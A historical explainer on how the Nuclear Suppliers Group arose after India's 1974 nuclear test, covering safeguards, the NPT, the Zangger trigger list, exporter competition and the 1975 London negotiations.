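# The Nuclear Suppliers Group and restraint in exports of sensitive nuclear technology

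## What did nuclear export rules cover before 1974, and what did India's test expose?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of governments that export nuclear material, equipment and technology. Its members sell on common conditions designed to keep buyers from using imports meant for power stations or research to develop weapons. The group began in 1975, when seven exporters (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) met in secret in London. A year earlier, India had exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had helped it build. The group's guidelines are not binding under international law, and each member applies them through its own export licensing.

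Nuclear exporters had some rules before 1974. What those rules covered and left out depends on how close an ordinary nuclear power industry comes to producing the material for a bomb.

### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear explosive needs either uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 or plutonium. The civilian fuel cycle leads close to both.

The nuclear fuel cycle starts with mined uranium, less than 1 per cent of which is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235, so an enrichment plant first raises it to a few per cent. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into fuel elements. In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. The spent fuel is highly radioactive, and a reprocessing plant must cut it up, dissolve it and chemically separate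 the plutonium before anyone can use it. The separated plutonium can then be used in new reactor fuel or in a bomb.

Enrichment gives a government the uranium route, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can in principle enrich uranium to much higher levels. American officials counted uranium as "highly enriched" from 20 per cent, and when they wrote about weapons they meant material above 90 per cent. Both figures come from the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), a secret interagency survey of the export problem written two months before India's test. The only commercial method then was gaseous diffusion, which few countries could afford because it needed enormous plants and enormous amounts of electricity. The committee worried more about the gas centrifuge, which was under development in the United States, the Soviet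 Union and Japan, and by a British, Dutch and West German partnership. Centrifuges use little power and work in small plants, so a government could hide them.

The officials thought the plutonium route, which depends on reprocessing, was the more immediate danger. Within a few years, many countries would have plutonium in quantity because their power reactors would produce it, and many of those countries would then lack only a reprocessing plant.

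Heavy water lets a country run a reactor without enriching uranium. Most reactors need a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary water does this but absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain the reaction. Heavy water, which contains the heavier isotope deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, absorbs very few. A country with its own uranium and a supply of heavy water can therefore run a reactor and make plutonium without relying on others for enriched fuel. Such reactors also make plutonium very efficiently, as the anti-nuclear group CCNR (1996) points out in its history of Canadian exports. For these reasons, exporters came to treat heavy-water production as sensitive technology, along with enrichment and reprocessing.

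### Safeguards on a purchase, or on a country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the agency's rules as they stood by 1968. The agency first reviews a plant's design to make sure inspectors can follow the material through it. The government then keeps accounts of all safeguarded material and a log of how the plant has run, and sends the agency regular reports. The government must report at once if more material has gone missing than normal losses explain. Inspectors visit to audit the books and verify the amounts.

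Inspectors have no power to guard the material or give orders to the staff, and the agency can ask a country to stop running a plant only if its governing board explicitly decides to. The National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee called the system "post facto" because it could detect a loss only after it had happened. Safeguards deter governments through the fear of discovery, so they do little against one that has already decided to face the consequences.

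Under the 1968 rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguarded nuclear material that came in under a supply agreement, material that had passed through a supplied reactor or plant, and any new material the buyer made with either. These are called project safeguards because they cover only a particular purchase and the material that results from it. Full-scope safeguards cover all nuclear material in the buyer's country, wherever it came from.

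Suppose a country has two similar reactors, one imported and one built by its own engineers and fueled with its own uranium. Under project safeguards, inspectors track the fuel that enters and leaves the imported reactor, and the plutonium in the spent fuel, even if the government moves it to its own reprocessing plant. They don't inspect the home-built reactor, so the government can extract plutonium from that reactor's spent fuel and make a bomb without breaking any safeguards agreement. The imported reactor may well have helped, because the engineers could train on it and copy its design. Under full-scope safeguards, inspectors account for the material in both reactors, and the government could make a bomb only by cheating or by building a third reactor in secret.

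India came close to this textbook case. Canada supplied the first two reactors at the Rajasthan nuclear power station, and India copied them to build others without safeguards, according to *India Nuclear Helpers*, a list compiled by the Wisconsin Project, an American research group that tracks such exports. On the day of the 1974 test, the State Department's intelligence bureau told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that India was building two large unsafeguarded reactors that could eventually produce plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons. The bureau's cable is in the Wilson Center's collection of declassified records, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

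The 1968 rules also allowed project safeguards on material to end when the agreement behind them expired, so a buyer with a short agreement might eventually hold the same plutonium without any inspection.

### What the treaty asked of exporters

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has exploded a device since. Article III.1 requires non-nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

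Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), covers exports. Members may not provide two kinds of goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the nuclear material is subject to "the safeguards required by this Article". The first is nuclear material itself, and the second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

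Exporters could read that phrase in two ways. Because the Article requires full-scope safeguards of the treaty's own members, they could take it to require the same of every customer. But the sentence attaches the safeguards to the nuclear material concerned, so they could equally well conclude that inspecting the material in the reactor they had sold was enough. They chose the narrower reading. This had the perverse effect that a country that had refused to join the treaty could buy a reactor and open only that one to inspectors, even though members had to open all their civilian plants.

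Article IV, by contrast, recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that they respect the ban on weapons. It also commits members to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", with special regard for developing countries. Article III.2 does not cover information, so the treaty encouraged members to share know-how without making safeguards a condition. A buyer that had accepted full-scope safeguards could also argue that it had met its obligations, and that an exporter who then withheld an enrichment or reprocessing plant was breaking the agreement. Buyers later made this argument against the London group.

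### The Zangger Committee's list

Article III.2 does not define "especially designed or prepared". A reactor vessel obviously qualifies, but a pump or a length of zirconium tube may not, so an exporter who read the phrase loosely could sell more than a competitor who read it strictly. In 1971 fifteen states that exported nuclear goods, or expected to, began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They wanted a shared definition and common conditions of sale "on a basis of fair commercial competition", in the words of the Zangger Committee's *History*. They kept the committee informal and its decisions non-binding. By 1972 they had agreed on the substance of both the definition and the conditions, and each government undertook to apply them through its own export law.

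The result was the trigger list, so called because the export of anything on it triggers safeguards. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) carries the full text. Besides nuclear material, it names:

- reactors able to make more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, with their pressure vessels, fuelling machines, control rods, pressure tubes, zirconium tubes and coolant pumps;
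- heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, above set yearly quantities;
- plants for reprocessing spent fuel, and equipment made specially for them;
- plants for making fuel elements;
- equipment made specially for enriching uranium.

Three conditions applied when a member sold any of this to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, and the Zangger Committee (2005) restated them for that year's treaty review conference. First, nuclear material that the exporter supplied, or that the buyer produced or processed in the supplied plant, could not go into nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Second, the buyer had to accept IAEA safeguards on that material. Third, the buyer could not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state also accepted safeguards.

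The committee had settled all this before India's test, but the first governments notified the IAEA only on 22 August 1974, three months after the test. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, attributes the delay to the Soviet Union's slowness in taking part. But the American officials writing in March 1974 reported that the Soviet Union, though not a member, had already agreed to comply, and that several members were withholding their final acceptance until France accepted too. The officials' account dates from the time and fits what they said about France in general.

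### Where the rules stopped

The trigger list's most obvious limit came from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Buyers outside the treaty had to accept safeguards only on projects that used their imports, so any reactor they built themselves remained uninspected.

The rules also did not cover know-how. The negotiators in Vienna had not discussed technology, because the treaty did not require safeguards when an exporter supplied only knowledge. A company needed safeguards to sell a reprocessing plant to a country outside the treaty, but not to sell the drawings or train the staff. The National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee thought that controlling technology might matter more than controlling equipment, since a country that could mass-produce its own centrifuges would no longer need a supplier. It also doubted that anyone could separate the two, because a competent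 engineer can learn so much by taking a machine apart. The list also omitted heavy-water plants until the committee in Vienna added them in December 1978.

The United States had faced both problems in its dealings with India. Indian officials had asked American companies to help design and build a heavy-water plant and a reactor, and had then refused international safeguards on them. Partly in response, the US Atomic Energy Commission changed its regulations in 1972 to require Americans to get specific permission before assisting foreign work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. Officials who described these events in 1974 saw ample evidence that several other suppliers, perhaps most, had laxer rules.

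The list also did not forbid any sales. It set the terms on which an exporter could sell a reprocessing plant, and an exporter that met those terms could claim to have done everything asked of it. The American officials anticipated this argument and wanted Washington to resist the view that safeguards made the sale of enrichment equipment automatically acceptable just because the equipment was on the list.

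France, a major exporter, had neither signed the treaty nor joined the committee. It had declared that it would behave exactly as if it had signed, but it had made no such statement about the trigger list. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, traces the French position to talks among Western suppliers in the 1960s, when France insisted on deciding each export case by case. He also quotes Charles Van Doren, an American official who came to regret that the committee had tied its work so closely to the treaty, since this made the list unacceptable to France. Other exporters feared that France would undercut them by selling listed items without safeguards. Members of the European Community had also promised not to restrict trade with one another, so West Germany or Italy might have no legal way to make a sale to France conditional on a French pledge about re-export.

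In March 1974, seven of the committee's fifteen members, including West Germany, Italy and Japan, had not yet ratified the treaty they were interpreting. American officials feared that if France stayed out, "the entire arrangement could collapse".

### The test of 18 May 1974

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water to run it. The reactor, named CIRUS after the countries involved, started up in 1960. India promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements provided for no inspection, partly because Canada had made its offer before the IAEA existed. Indian scientists later extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 they exploded a device underground in the Rajasthan desert. The Indian government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion",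 a technique that engineers in several countries then hoped to use for excavation and mining. In a cable from New Delhi on the day of the test, the American diplomat David Schneider recalled that the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not regard any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use (Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had given a similar warning. India read the agreements differently, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), it has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design.

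In *Why was the NSG created?*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group says the explosion showed how nuclear technology "transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused". This is true, but it does not make clear which rules had failed. Inspectors had no right to enter CIRUS, so the misuse there was not something they had missed. Had Canada sold the same reactor under the Zangger conditions, India would have had to accept safeguards on the plutonium, and the wording on "other nuclear explosive devices" would have explicitly ruled out a peaceful explosion. The trigger list therefore already covered exports like CIRUS. It did not address the possibility that India could take plutonium from reactors it had copied, or that another buyer could import a reprocessing plant under safeguards and learn from it how to build a second.

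American officials had reached much the same view nearly eight weeks before the test, in a paper by the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee dated 25 March 1974. President Nixon had asked for the paper the previous October, mainly out of concern about exports of highly enriched uranium, and the officials had widened it to cover plutonium and the plants that make both materials. They recommended talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology on "desirable new constraints or guidelines". They did not want to use the Zangger Committee, which they considered too closely bound to the letter of the treaty. They had in mind quiet conversations, first with the British, Dutch and West German centrifuge partners, then with France, South Africa and Japan, and possibly with the Soviet Union last. They also wanted to avoid appearing to harass West European firms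 or to provoke a dispute over Article IV before the treaty's first review conference in 1975.

The test made this plan urgent. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger had shown much interest in the treaty before, and in public the White House, deep in the Watergate scandal, played the explosion down. Yet on 3 June, sixteen days after the test, Kissinger signed the directive that approved the consultations, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 255*. Two weeks later he met the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, whose government had supplied the reactor. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts that Kissinger conceded that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy" too. Sharp asked him what they should tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear power, and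 Kissinger seems to have had no answer.

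## Why did one exporter's refusal so often become another's sale?

Argentina and Egypt could buy from other suppliers, whatever Kissinger and Sharp decided to tell them. The United States was still the most important nuclear supplier in 1974, but French and West German firms were catching up and needed foreign customers. A government that refused a buyer on security grounds could therefore lose the order without keeping the technology out of that country's hands.

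### More buyers and more sellers

Oil prices rose about fourfold within months in the oil shock of 1973, and many developing countries took a new interest in nuclear power. In July 1974, two months after the Indian test, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new long-term contracts to enrich uranium. Western Europe and Japan depended on American enriched uranium to run their reactors. Sarkar describes the decision as commercial and announced with little thought for how allies would react. It gave France and West Germany another reason to master the whole fuel cycle themselves and to sell what they learned, in the same summer that the United States set out to restrain new suppliers of enrichment technology.

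France's share of the nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–69 to 18 per cent in 1975–79, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent, according to figures Sarkar takes from a 1984 book by Rodney Jones and colleagues. The first London meetings took place in 1975, so both countries were winning a larger share of the market while they negotiated about restraint.

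A National Security Council study of December 1974 warned that customers might turn to suppliers with less rigorous controls. An Indian diplomat in Washington had reported home that November that some State Department officials had concluded the United States should sell more reactors, since a rival who took the order might not insist on equally strict safeguards. But any exporter can use this argument. *Foreign nuclear sales continue*, published in *Energy Digest* in 1976, described the result: Kissinger was pressing other countries to cancel nuclear sales while his own department endorsed an agreement for new American ones, under what officials called "the toughest safeguards ever". West European governments understandably suspected that Washington wanted to take away their commercial gains.

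### Two industries that needed exports

The French state ran almost all of the country's nuclear industry. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) handled research and the fuel cycle, the state utility Electricité de France bought the power stations, and a single company, Framatome, built the reactors. The CEA also had a near monopoly over export policy until Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president in May 1974, challenged it. Even then, the foreign ministry had few nuclear experts, so diplomats often asked people at the CEA, who favoured exports, whether a sale was dangerous. Someone at the CEA told one diplomat that anyone could do reprocessing.

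Framatome's monopoly at home did not pay for its investments, according to the Multinational Monitor (1983), and by the mid-1970s most industrial countries kept out foreign reactors to protect their own manufacturers, which left developing countries as the remaining market. Sarkar calls the French home market saturated in one passage and strong in another. Heavy French investment after the oil shock fits the second description better, but a company with plenty of orders at home can still need foreign ones to cover its costs. Elli, in *Adapting to a Bearish Nuclear Market*, describes a longer trend in which each country had a national champion and the industry's capacity outgrew demand at home.

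West Germany's nuclear industry was private and had no single centre. Kraftwerk Union, a Siemens subsidiary, had a monopoly on reactors, but the chemical company Hoechst worked on the fuel cycle, Dresdner Bank supplied capital and the utility RWE bought power plants. Their executives coordinated through supervisory boards and overlapping shareholdings. The economics ministry issued export licences, and the research ministry paid for development and represented the country at the IAEA. Both ministries opposed export controls. The economy depended on exports, and officials treated nuclear plants much like any other machinery.

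Building reactors in West Germany was also becoming harder. In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the movement against nuclear power spread. West German firms attracted developing countries with packages that combined plants with finance, training and technology, most famously in the June 1975 agreement with Brazil.

The difference between the two industries affected how other governments could influence them. An American president could reach a deal with Giscard, who had some power to make the state-controlled French industry comply. In Bonn, even if the foreign ministry agreed with the Americans, it might still have to persuade the ministry that issued the export licence.

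### When does undercutting pay?

An example with invented numbers shows why good intentions were not enough. Two exporters compete for a contract worth 6 to the winner. Each can insist on strict safeguards or offer lax terms. The buyer prefers lax terms, so a lax seller always beats a strict one. If both offer the same terms, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 3. A lax sale makes another nuclear-armed state more likely, so each exporter loses security worth c, whichever of them made the sale.

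| Terms offered | Payoffs at c = 2 (first, second exporter) | Payoffs at c = 4 (first, second exporter) |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First lax, second strict | 4, −2 | 2, −4 |
| Both lax | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

At c = 2 the exporters face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with lax terms whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 against a strict rival and 1 instead of −2 against a lax one. So both offer lax terms and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by staying strict.

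When the expected harm from a sale is c = 4, an exporter with a strict rival gets 3 by staying strict and only 6 − 4 = 2 by undercutting, so each will stay strict if the other does. At c = 3 both choices bring 3, and below that, undercutting brings more. The value of the contract stays the same and only the expected harm changes, so convincing a rival government that a sale is dangerous can work as well as compensating it for lost business.

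Even an exporter that fears the consequences (c = 4) does better by being lax if it expects its rival to be lax, because it will suffer the harm anyway and may as well compete for the contract. If p is the probability it gives to its rival staying strict, strictness is the better choice only when p is greater than 3/c. At c = 4, p must exceed 75 per cent, which is a high level of confidence to have in a competitor it never talks to. Restraint is harder to sustain with more sellers. With three equal exporters, each can expect only 2 from staying strict, while an undercutter still wins the whole 6, so c has to exceed 4 before strict terms can hold. Gheorghe (2019) makes the same point about the real market in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*: unless suppliers form a cartel, they compete more fiercely as their number grows, and buyers can play them off against each other.

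The example understates the problem by giving both exporters the same c. American officials thought their West German counterparts were barely aware of the risks in selling to countries close to acquiring a bomb. Some French Gaullists believed that more nuclear-armed states would weaken the superpowers and give France more room for manoeuvre, which would make c negative for France. If one exporter puts c at 2 and the other at 4, the first will offer lax terms whatever the second does, and the second gives up its chance of the contract without preventing the sale.

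### The superpowers' version of the problem

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) uses a formal model to study a similar rivalry, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies instead of contracts. Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired the bomb and became much more difficult allies. Both superpowers came to see the spread of weapons as more harmful to themselves, and they worked together to stop it, partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. In the terms of the sales example, c had risen and each side had found a way to be more confident in the other.

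Unlike a mere exporter, the superpowers could also coerce countries that wanted a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think this was practical only because most countries gave up nuclear weapons willingly, in return for others doing the same. That part of their theory fits the nuclear market of 1974 poorly, because there were more than two sellers and the United States had to persuade allies it could not command.

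In his review of the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that troublesome allies caused the change. He gives more weight to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left both superpowers vulnerable, and to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. On that view, the expected harm depended on the buyer, so a government could be strict about one customer and relaxed about another. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's test.

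### The Borsig compressors

India was building a heavy-water plant at Kota, in Rajasthan, beside its two Canadian-designed reactors. The government had approved the plant in 1970 to produce 100 tonnes a year, according to the Heavy Water Board's *Historical Milestone*. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada and the United States refused to license the large compressors the plant needed, because India would neither accept full-scope safeguards nor promise not to use them in work on further explosions.

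After Allis-Chalmers failed to get Canadian and American permission, India turned to Borsig, a West Berlin firm that made the same type of compressor under licence from Allis-Chalmers. The West German government approved the export in July 1975. Officials had argued about it, but such compressors have many ordinary uses, including in gas pipelines, and these were not specially designed for a heavy-water plant. Borsig did not ask India for safeguards because it feared losing the order.

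The sale had precedents. According to the Wisconsin Project, West German companies had supplied India's heavy-water plants at Nangal and Talcher, and French companies had helped build two more, all without safeguards. When Washington asked for safeguards on Talcher after the test, a West German official replied that the export permit was over two years old, that the manufacturer might sue for damages, and that heavy-water plants were not on the trigger list.

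The United States also let a sensitive export go ahead. In December 1974 Kissinger had to decide whether the American company Union Carbide could supply trays for an Indian heavy-water plant, also without safeguards. (The trays are the plates inside a plant's towers on which gas and water meet.) He approved the export in January 1975, arguing that each sale to India deserved its own decision. American officials then began to look seriously at the trigger list's omission of such equipment.

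Because Borsig was in West Berlin, which was still formally under Allied control, it also needed permission from the Allied Kommandatura, through which the United States, Britain and France supervised the city. This requirement offered an unusual way to intervene. In September 1975 the State Department told its ambassador in Bonn to have the decision quietly postponed, since the press might accuse the Allies of damaging the city's economy. Britain and France supported the Americans. They later brought in Canada so that the objections would not seem to come only from occupying powers.

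Werner Rouget, who dealt with nuclear affairs at the West German foreign ministry, shared the American concern. He wanted India to accept safeguards and rule out any use of the compressors in explosions, and he proposed that the suppliers in London agree on a rule for compressors. But the economics ministry had already approved the licence and did not want to reverse itself. Together with the research ministry, it collected evidence that the compressors were conventional goods. Rouget also feared a lawsuit from Borsig. In May 1976 his government told the Americans that it would rather handle the matter in Bonn than leave it to the Kommandatura. It had told Borsig that no licence would follow, and Rouget described the case as "sleeping".

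In January 1977 the West German government decided to add compressors for heavy-water plants to its export control list. Because the same machine could have a harmless use, officials would identify controlled compressors by both their technical features and their destination. They told Borsig that the change would apply to its existing order, and rumours followed that the firm planned to ship the compressors before the change took effect. As a compromise, the government offered to let India have the compressors if it promised not to make explosives with material from any reactor that used the plant's heavy water. India refused. Under pressure from industry, officials even considered having Borsig build the compressors in West Germany proper, where the Allies had no veto.

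In May 1978 the foreign ministry finally told the American embassy that the deal had been cancelled. That September the embassy learned that India did not regard the cancellation as a "major problem". Further inquiries supported this, suggesting that India had dropped the purchase in 1976 and decided to make the compressors itself, so diplomats had spent about two years trying to stop a sale that India no longer needed.

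India probably had East German technical help with the Kota compressors, and a Czechoslovak company supplied those for Talcher. The historian N. Piers Ludlow, reviewing Sarkar's work, concludes that Eastern bloc suppliers provided what a West German firm could not. This is broadly right but slightly oversimplified, since the Czechoslovak machines went to a different plant and the evidence for East German help at Kota comes from the embassy's Indian contacts. Sarkar raises only the possibility that Borsig itself was involved through East German firms. The outcome is awkward for the Nuclear Suppliers Group because East Germany and Czechoslovakia had both joined it in 1976–77, during the dispute.

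Replacement suppliers sometimes required safeguards. After Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India in May 1976, the Soviet Union agreed to sell India 200 tonnes of heavy water under a contract that, according to American telegrams in the Ford Library, required IAEA safeguards. A German broker later smuggled at least 130 tons of Chinese heavy water into India for its uninspected reactors. The Wisconsin Project's *Dateline New Delhi* points out that neither China nor India was breaking an international obligation, because neither had then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted the suppliers' guidelines.

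## How were rival exporters brought into secret talks in London?

Kissinger began to work out an answer on 12 July 1974, less than a month after his talk with Sharp. He told his staff he was willing to assume that the spread of nuclear weapons was probably inevitable, but he still wanted to slow it. Winston Lord, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, replied that most suppliers were already serious about the problem. "The only problem is France in the near term," he said, and even France was holding up a contract with India for the moment, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger’s Analytical Staff Meeting*.

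On 2 August Kissinger decided to go ahead with a suppliers' project, starting by approaching the Soviet Union and France. He did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America, so those countries ought to share the work.

Historians know about the talks that followed mostly from American and British files. William Burr collected many of the American files for the National Security Archive and used them in his article *A Scheme of 'Control'* (2014). He points out that French law has closed France's nuclear records, so much of the evidence for French positions consists of notes by people who were trying to change those positions.

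### Seven governments or twenty

Kissinger next had to choose whom to invite. In late August, *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, by Lord and the director, Fred Iklé, set out two options: a quiet meeting of the seven main suppliers, or a well-publicised conference with at least nine more countries, including India.

The larger conference would have looked less like a cartel, and it would have included Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia, three of the strongest supporters of non-proliferation. But India would be hard to leave out, and Iklé and Lord expected it to pose as the defender of countries without nuclear technology and prevent any agreement on restraint. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil would also want to attend. Iklé and Lord also pointed out that some governments would be more willing to practise restraint than to promise it in public.

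Most of the State Department's bureaus preferred the small meeting. The East Asian bureau disagreed because it thought Japan would be more comfortable in a less exclusive gathering, and the African bureau wanted South Africa included. On 7 September Kissinger chose the small meeting. Iklé and Lord had suggested that the seven describe themselves as a nucleus that might grow, to lessen the offence to the countries left out.

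Isabelle Anstey, in her article *Negotiating Nuclear Control* (2018) on the trigger lists of the 1970s, notes that the London group was not the first forum of nuclear suppliers. Stewart adds that the Western suppliers' talks of the 1960s also began in secret, but became public and caused some consternation in countries such as South Africa.

### The five-point paper

By early October 1974 the State Department had a short paper for the other governments to consider. Stewart gives the version in the American invitation, which described the points as only indicative. Suppliers would:

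- cooperate with non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use;
- require IAEA safeguards on what they supplied, with suitable terms for how long these lasted and how they covered the nuclear material produced;
- show "special restraint" in supplying weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing technology;
- require physical protection of materials and plants;
- perhaps set stringent conditions on sensitive exports to places where they would add to the risk of conflict or instability.

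The most contentious idea, under the third point, was comprehensive safeguards. As Burr summarises the paper, this special restraint would require a country that wanted an enrichment or reprocessing plant to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The Americans also wanted such plants to be multinational.

The department sent its Moscow embassy a telegram about the project on 17 October. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could become one, and it had followed non-proliferation norms in its past deals. American officials were less sure how it would feel about being the only communist government in a group of American allies. The idea of starting with a nucleus helped here too, because a larger group could include Soviet allies.

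By 21 December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would come if all the key suppliers did, which in practice meant France. Japan had not replied. West Germany's condition made commercial sense, because it would have lost business to France if it had promised strict terms and France had stayed out. Japan's reasons for not replying are less clear. Iklé and Lord had thought that Japan might dislike a small, cartel-like meeting, and American officials considered it unlikely to join without France. If France refused, three of the seven exporters could therefore have been absent from the talks.

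### The price of French entry

President Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August, put the idea to Giscard on the island of Martinique on 16 December. Giscard agreed in principle but was wary of an arrangement like COCOM, the committee through which the Western allies controlled exports to communist countries, where each member could veto another's sales. COCOM had once taken three years to clear a sale of electronics to Poland. Kissinger assured him that the suppliers would only agree on safeguards, after which "all of us could sell all the reactors they can" without reference to any central authority. "We just don't want competition in safeguards," he said. In the sales example's terms, Kissinger was offering France the outcome in which every exporter is strict and each keeps an equal chance of the contract. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records Ford promising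 not to act until France did.

French and American officials went through the five points that winter. According to a British briefing on their talks, *Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023), the French had no objection to the first two. They opposed any general commitment to non-proliferation and any requirement for safeguards on a buyer's whole fuel cycle, and they were wary of the fifth point. But they were open to multinational plants and interested in safeguards on any later plant a buyer built from supplied technology or designs. Such safeguards would address the problem of copied plants, which India had exposed.

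The Americans suggested holding the conference in Paris. According to another British report, *Pages 39-40 from FCO 66751* (2023), the French proposed London instead. The group was nicknamed the London Club as a result.

The French told the Americans that they did not want to join a cartel of nuclear "haves" or seem to be ganging up on countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also feared that the others would isolate them at the conference and make them look like renegades. The Americans had some idea of what might persuade France. It had its status as a nuclear power to protect, had invested heavily in enrichment, and depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. The Americans did not know that Giscard himself had become more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons.

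By the spring of 1975 American officials were in a hurry to start talks because they thought the safeguards in West Germany's planned nuclear sale to Brazil were too loose. They wanted to discuss the sale in a suppliers' group, but West Germany would not join one without France. Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, that he did not want any major supplier to be isolated. Sauvagnargues replied that French concessions had reached the "limits of our possibilities", and he asked for assurances. Kissinger gave them to the French ambassador on 18 April, and the State Department set them out the next day in a telegram to Paris, *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975). The group would agree by consensus, its decisions would not be retroactive, and its meetings would be "informal and confidential".

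The talks worked by consensus, so every member had a veto. When French officials observed that the result would be the least common denominator, George Vest, the State Department's chief negotiator in the talks, answered that this was "the nature of such activities". Members kept this veto after the first negotiation because the finished guidelines required unanimous consent for any amendment.

The promise about retroactivity protected contracts that France had already signed. It may have mattered less than it seemed, because the terms the seven were moving towards would have allowed the most worrying sales anyway. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* warned Kissinger before the September 1975 meeting that West Germany could still supply Brazil and that France could go ahead with its reprocessing deals with South Korea and Pakistan. Washington had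 to pursue each case separately with the governments concerned.

Confidentiality let France take part without having to defend a published text to developing countries. The talks didn't stay secret for long. On 16 October 1975 the *Financial Times* described the state of the negotiations, and a British official complained to the Americans that the article could damage French cooperation.

### Agreement on everything except full scope

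The seven first met in London on 23 April 1975. That date comes from a memorandum that Elliott and Lodal wrote within weeks of the meeting, and it is probably right, though Burr's guide gives 25 April. Some reference works put the first meeting in November 1975, but that was the fourth, at which the seven settled the text of their guidelines.

That day the suppliers agreed that a buyer would have to promise not to use its imports to make a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them physically and attach the same conditions to any re-export. The suppliers also seemed willing to consult in pairs about sales to unstable regions. They differed seriously only over enrichment and reprocessing exports. France would not make these depend on full-scope safeguards, and West Germany generally supported France. The others would not accept stricter conditions than France did, whatever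 their own views.

The group asked the United States to write a new paper for its second meeting, in June. The American draft left out full-scope safeguards and proposed the strongest terms the drafters thought France would accept. Supplier and buyer would agree on where spent fuel could be reprocessed and stored. The buyer could not enrich uranium to weapons grade without the supplier's written consent. The supplier would share in owning and running any enrichment or reprocessing plant, and any copy of the plant would come under the same restraints as the original. In June the seven still disagreed over whether multinational ownership should be compulsory, and they had not settled the question of full-scope safeguards.

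At the third meeting, on 16–17 September, Canada pressed suppliers to require "full-scope safeguards", a term its delegates had coined, of every buyer. British officials had earlier counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more that would go along if France did. Vest (1975), in *September 16-17 Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting*, reported to Kissinger that the French said the proposal was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". The French had a point, since the Canadian rule would have made countries that had refused to sign the treaty accept one of its main obligations as a condition of trade. France had not signed the treaty either and did not want to enforce it on others.

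In talks with the Americans, the French proposed a substitute for the Canadian plan (U.S. Embassy London, *French-U.S. Consultations on Nuclear Suppliers Meeting*, 1975). They favored a traditional reading of the "contamination principle", under which safeguards would apply to any material produced in an exported plant. They said this would be "the practical equivalent" of the Canadian plan, but it would still have left home-built reactors that ran on local uranium uninspected.

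British officials had looked at a stronger version in August, in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. According to a letter that Stewart quotes, the tactical reasoning was that France might find this version almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards, and might then settle for a rule that required them only of buyers of sensitive equipment and technology.

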